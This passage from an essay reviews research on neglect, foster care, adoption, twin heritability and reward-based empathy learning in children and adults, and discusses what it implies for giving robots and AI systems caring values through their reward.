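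### Children without families

Twin and adoption studies mostly compare adequate homes, but the Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied children living in institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months from six Romanian institutions in 2001. They drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families the researchers had trained and which would stay in ordinary care. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

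At age 12, children who had lived in institutions had more callous-unemotional traits than those who had not, according to Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?*. The effect of foster care depended on how the researchers analysed the scores. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, which reviews the trial, reports no significant difference in average scores between the foster-care and ordinary-care groups. But children in ordinary care were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high traits. Foster care may mainly have prevented the worst outcomes, but the evidence would be stronger if the average scores had also differed significantly.

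Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) found that foster care helped boys more than girls. Among the boys, how well caregivers responded to a child's distress at 42 months explained part of the benefit, but the caregivers' warmth did not. This is some of the best human evidence for caregiver scaffolding, because it suggests that responding to what a child is going through matters more than affection alone. Paulus and colleagues found that infants' concern in the second year was related to how sensitively their mothers responded to them.

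The same review describes a six-week compassion course that made no measurable difference to teenagers in foster care, whose average age was nearly 15. Help may be less effective at that age, or the course may have had too little effect to measure because six weeks of classes is a much smaller change than a new family.

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children whom British families had adopted from Romania in the early 1990s. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well in the long run as adoptees born in Britain. Many who had stayed longer still had problems as young adults, such as inattention, autism-like difficulties or unusual friendliness towards strangers. In Bucharest, children who moved to foster families before about age two recovered better on some measures, including attachment to a caregiver.

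These ages look like the ends of critical periods, but they may instead reflect how long the children spent in institutions. Most had entered as young babies, so those who left later had also been there longer. Six months could be the age at which a critical period ends, or the longest period of neglect from which a child can still recover. Sam and colleagues had the same difficulty with language models, because starting safety lessons earlier also meant giving more of them.

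The institutions also deprived children of almost everything at once, including conversation, play and individual attention. The studies therefore show that children need someone to look after them, but not that they need lessons in a particular order. As with the blurred images, this is evidence that a terrible start does lasting damage, which doesn't establish that a good start gives lasting protection.

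### How families can matter so much and so little

Growing up in an institution can badly harm a child's concern for others even if the choice of family makes almost no difference by the age of seven. Twin studies measure what explains the differences between children, and a cause that hardly varies can't explain many of them. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* compares this to water, which doesn't explain the differences between fish because all fish live in it.

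Care can explain little of the variation among ordinary families and still have a large effect on a child deprived of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra point of care on a scale from 0 to 10 adds 2 points to a child's concern for others. Ordinary families average 8 for care with a standard deviation of 0.5, so care contributes a variance of 2² × 0.5² = 1. If genes and everything else contribute 9, the total variance is 10, and care explains only 10% of it. A child in an institution that scores 1 for care would end up 14 points below average, or more than four standard deviations, even though each point of care has the same effect in both settings.

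Care might also work more like a vitamin, where too little does harm but extra makes no difference once a child has enough. The twin studies can't show which possibility is true, because their results would look much the same either way.

The twin studies fit fairly well with the strictest reading of the compact-generator hypothesis, that any ordinary upbringing will do. The evidence from institutions fits the looser reading, that a very different environment should produce different people even if their drives are normal. Ordinary homes are a poor guide for designers to how much care can vary, because a robot's training could easily be stranger than any childhood.

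### A challenge from genetics

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks heritability counts against shard theory, Pope and Turner's version of the compact-generator hypothesis. In his view, shard theory makes the mind too much of a blank slate by giving genes only a few crude drives and leaving the rest to learning. He cites a 2015 combined analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits. On average, genes explained 49% of the differences between people, and the shared family environment usually explained very little. Other studies find genetic influence on political, religious and moral values.

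Miller adds that if genes only set up a few drives before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates. The figures for kindness instead show it growing between the ages of two and seven.

Pope replied that shard theory makes no strong prediction about how heritable a value is. The theory concerns how genes can influence values, and he had always assumed that genes explain about half of the differences in people's values. Byrnes, who shares many of shard theory's assumptions about the brain, goes further and expects genetic influence to grow with age. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he suggests that people are born with slightly different reward functions and spend their lives finding out what suits them. A girl whose drives would make her love authoritarian politics can't become an authoritarian if she never hears the arguments. As an adult, she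 chooses her own friends and books, so she is more likely to come across those arguments.

A child's behaviour at home reflects what is rewarding there. Once she leaves, she learns what is rewarding elsewhere, and much of her parents' influence fades. Byrnes allows for exceptions such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. One reader added that even if people could in principle keep exploring, a lifetime may be too short to move far from where they started. Real robots that explore very little could have the same problem.

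Byrnes's reply is persuasive because the hypothesis is that people have few drives, and even a few can vary in strength from person to person. Miller is right that the genome can do more than program a liking for sugar, and some drives may be intricate. But heritability can't show how many drives there are. If a factory made a thousand household robots with the same drives, every difference in their values would come from experience or chance, so the heritability of those values would be zero, even if the drives were the main reason all the robots cared about children.

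Byrnes also explains why parents have so little control over what children end up wanting. Parents can't see a child's thoughts, so they sometimes reward bad behaviour they failed to notice. The child may not even enjoy their praise. In his illustration, parents praise the child a few times a day, while a child who finds defiance exciting gets a precisely timed reward for it up to 3,000 times a day. Designers have much more power over a robot, because they write its reward and can inspect some of what happens inside it. So the weak effects of human parenting are poor evidence that a robot's caregivers would also have weak effects, particularly if its designers connected the caregivers' approval directly to the reward.

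### Learning to care about a cartoon character

In *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, published in 2025, Yi Zhang, Leor Hackel and colleagues tested whether rewards can teach people to care. They ran four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. As Wachtel describes in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character have good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, they saw a number rise or fall to show their own gain or loss. Some gained when the character was happy, and others gained when it was unhappy.

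Participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, even when they were no longer rewarded. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character and sometimes had to give up points to choose the card it would like. Those who had learned to link its happiness with their own gain were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

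This is close to what a fixed empathy reward is supposed to do. It also improves on Pope and Turner's picture of a child who learns to value whatever leads to a smile. The participants seem to have valued the character's happiness itself, which they could recognise in situations they hadn't seen before, so their concern should be more general than an attachment to smiling faces. But the new situations involved the same character, and caring about a stranger would be a harder test.

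The concern's survival without reward is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. In Byrnes's argument against empathy by default, unrewarded concern fades gradually. With the learning rate of 0.1 in that example, 59% of it would be left after five unrewarded scenes, so fading concern could easily still be present in a short test. The participants were also adults who had cared about people for decades, and the experiments redirected that ability towards a cartoon, so they can't show whether reward would create concern in a learner that had none. Part of the difference between the groups may have come from people learning to care less because the character's happiness cost them money.

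### Where children stop being a guide

Evolution shaped children to learn from the kind of childhood they usually get. Miller compares this to lungs, which need oxygen to grow properly but don't learn their structure from the air. A baby's brain may likewise need a caregiver but inherit most of its plan for responding to one. A robot that had the same experiences without that plan might learn very little from them. So copying a good childhood isn't enough if researchers don't know which parts of the result came from the child.

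Children also make their early mistakes about other people's feelings while their small bodies limit the damage they can do. If some three-month-olds do feel concern, they can't act on it for many months, and it takes years before they are strong enough to hurt an adult badly. A household robot could be strong enough to injure someone on its first day, unless its designers kept it weak.

The other difference is that children grow up among people who can retaliate. A boy who snatches toys soon finds that other children snatch them back or refuse to play with him. Zhang, Hackel and colleagues think their findings may explain why empathy often grows in families, classrooms and teams, where one person's success tends to benefit everyone, and why it may be harder to develop where one person's gain is another's loss. People of roughly equal power have constant reasons to be considerate of each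 other, and those reasons may partly account for what looks like a lasting effect of upbringing. An AI that needed nobody's help and feared nobody's anger would not have these reasons unless its designers built them into its reward.
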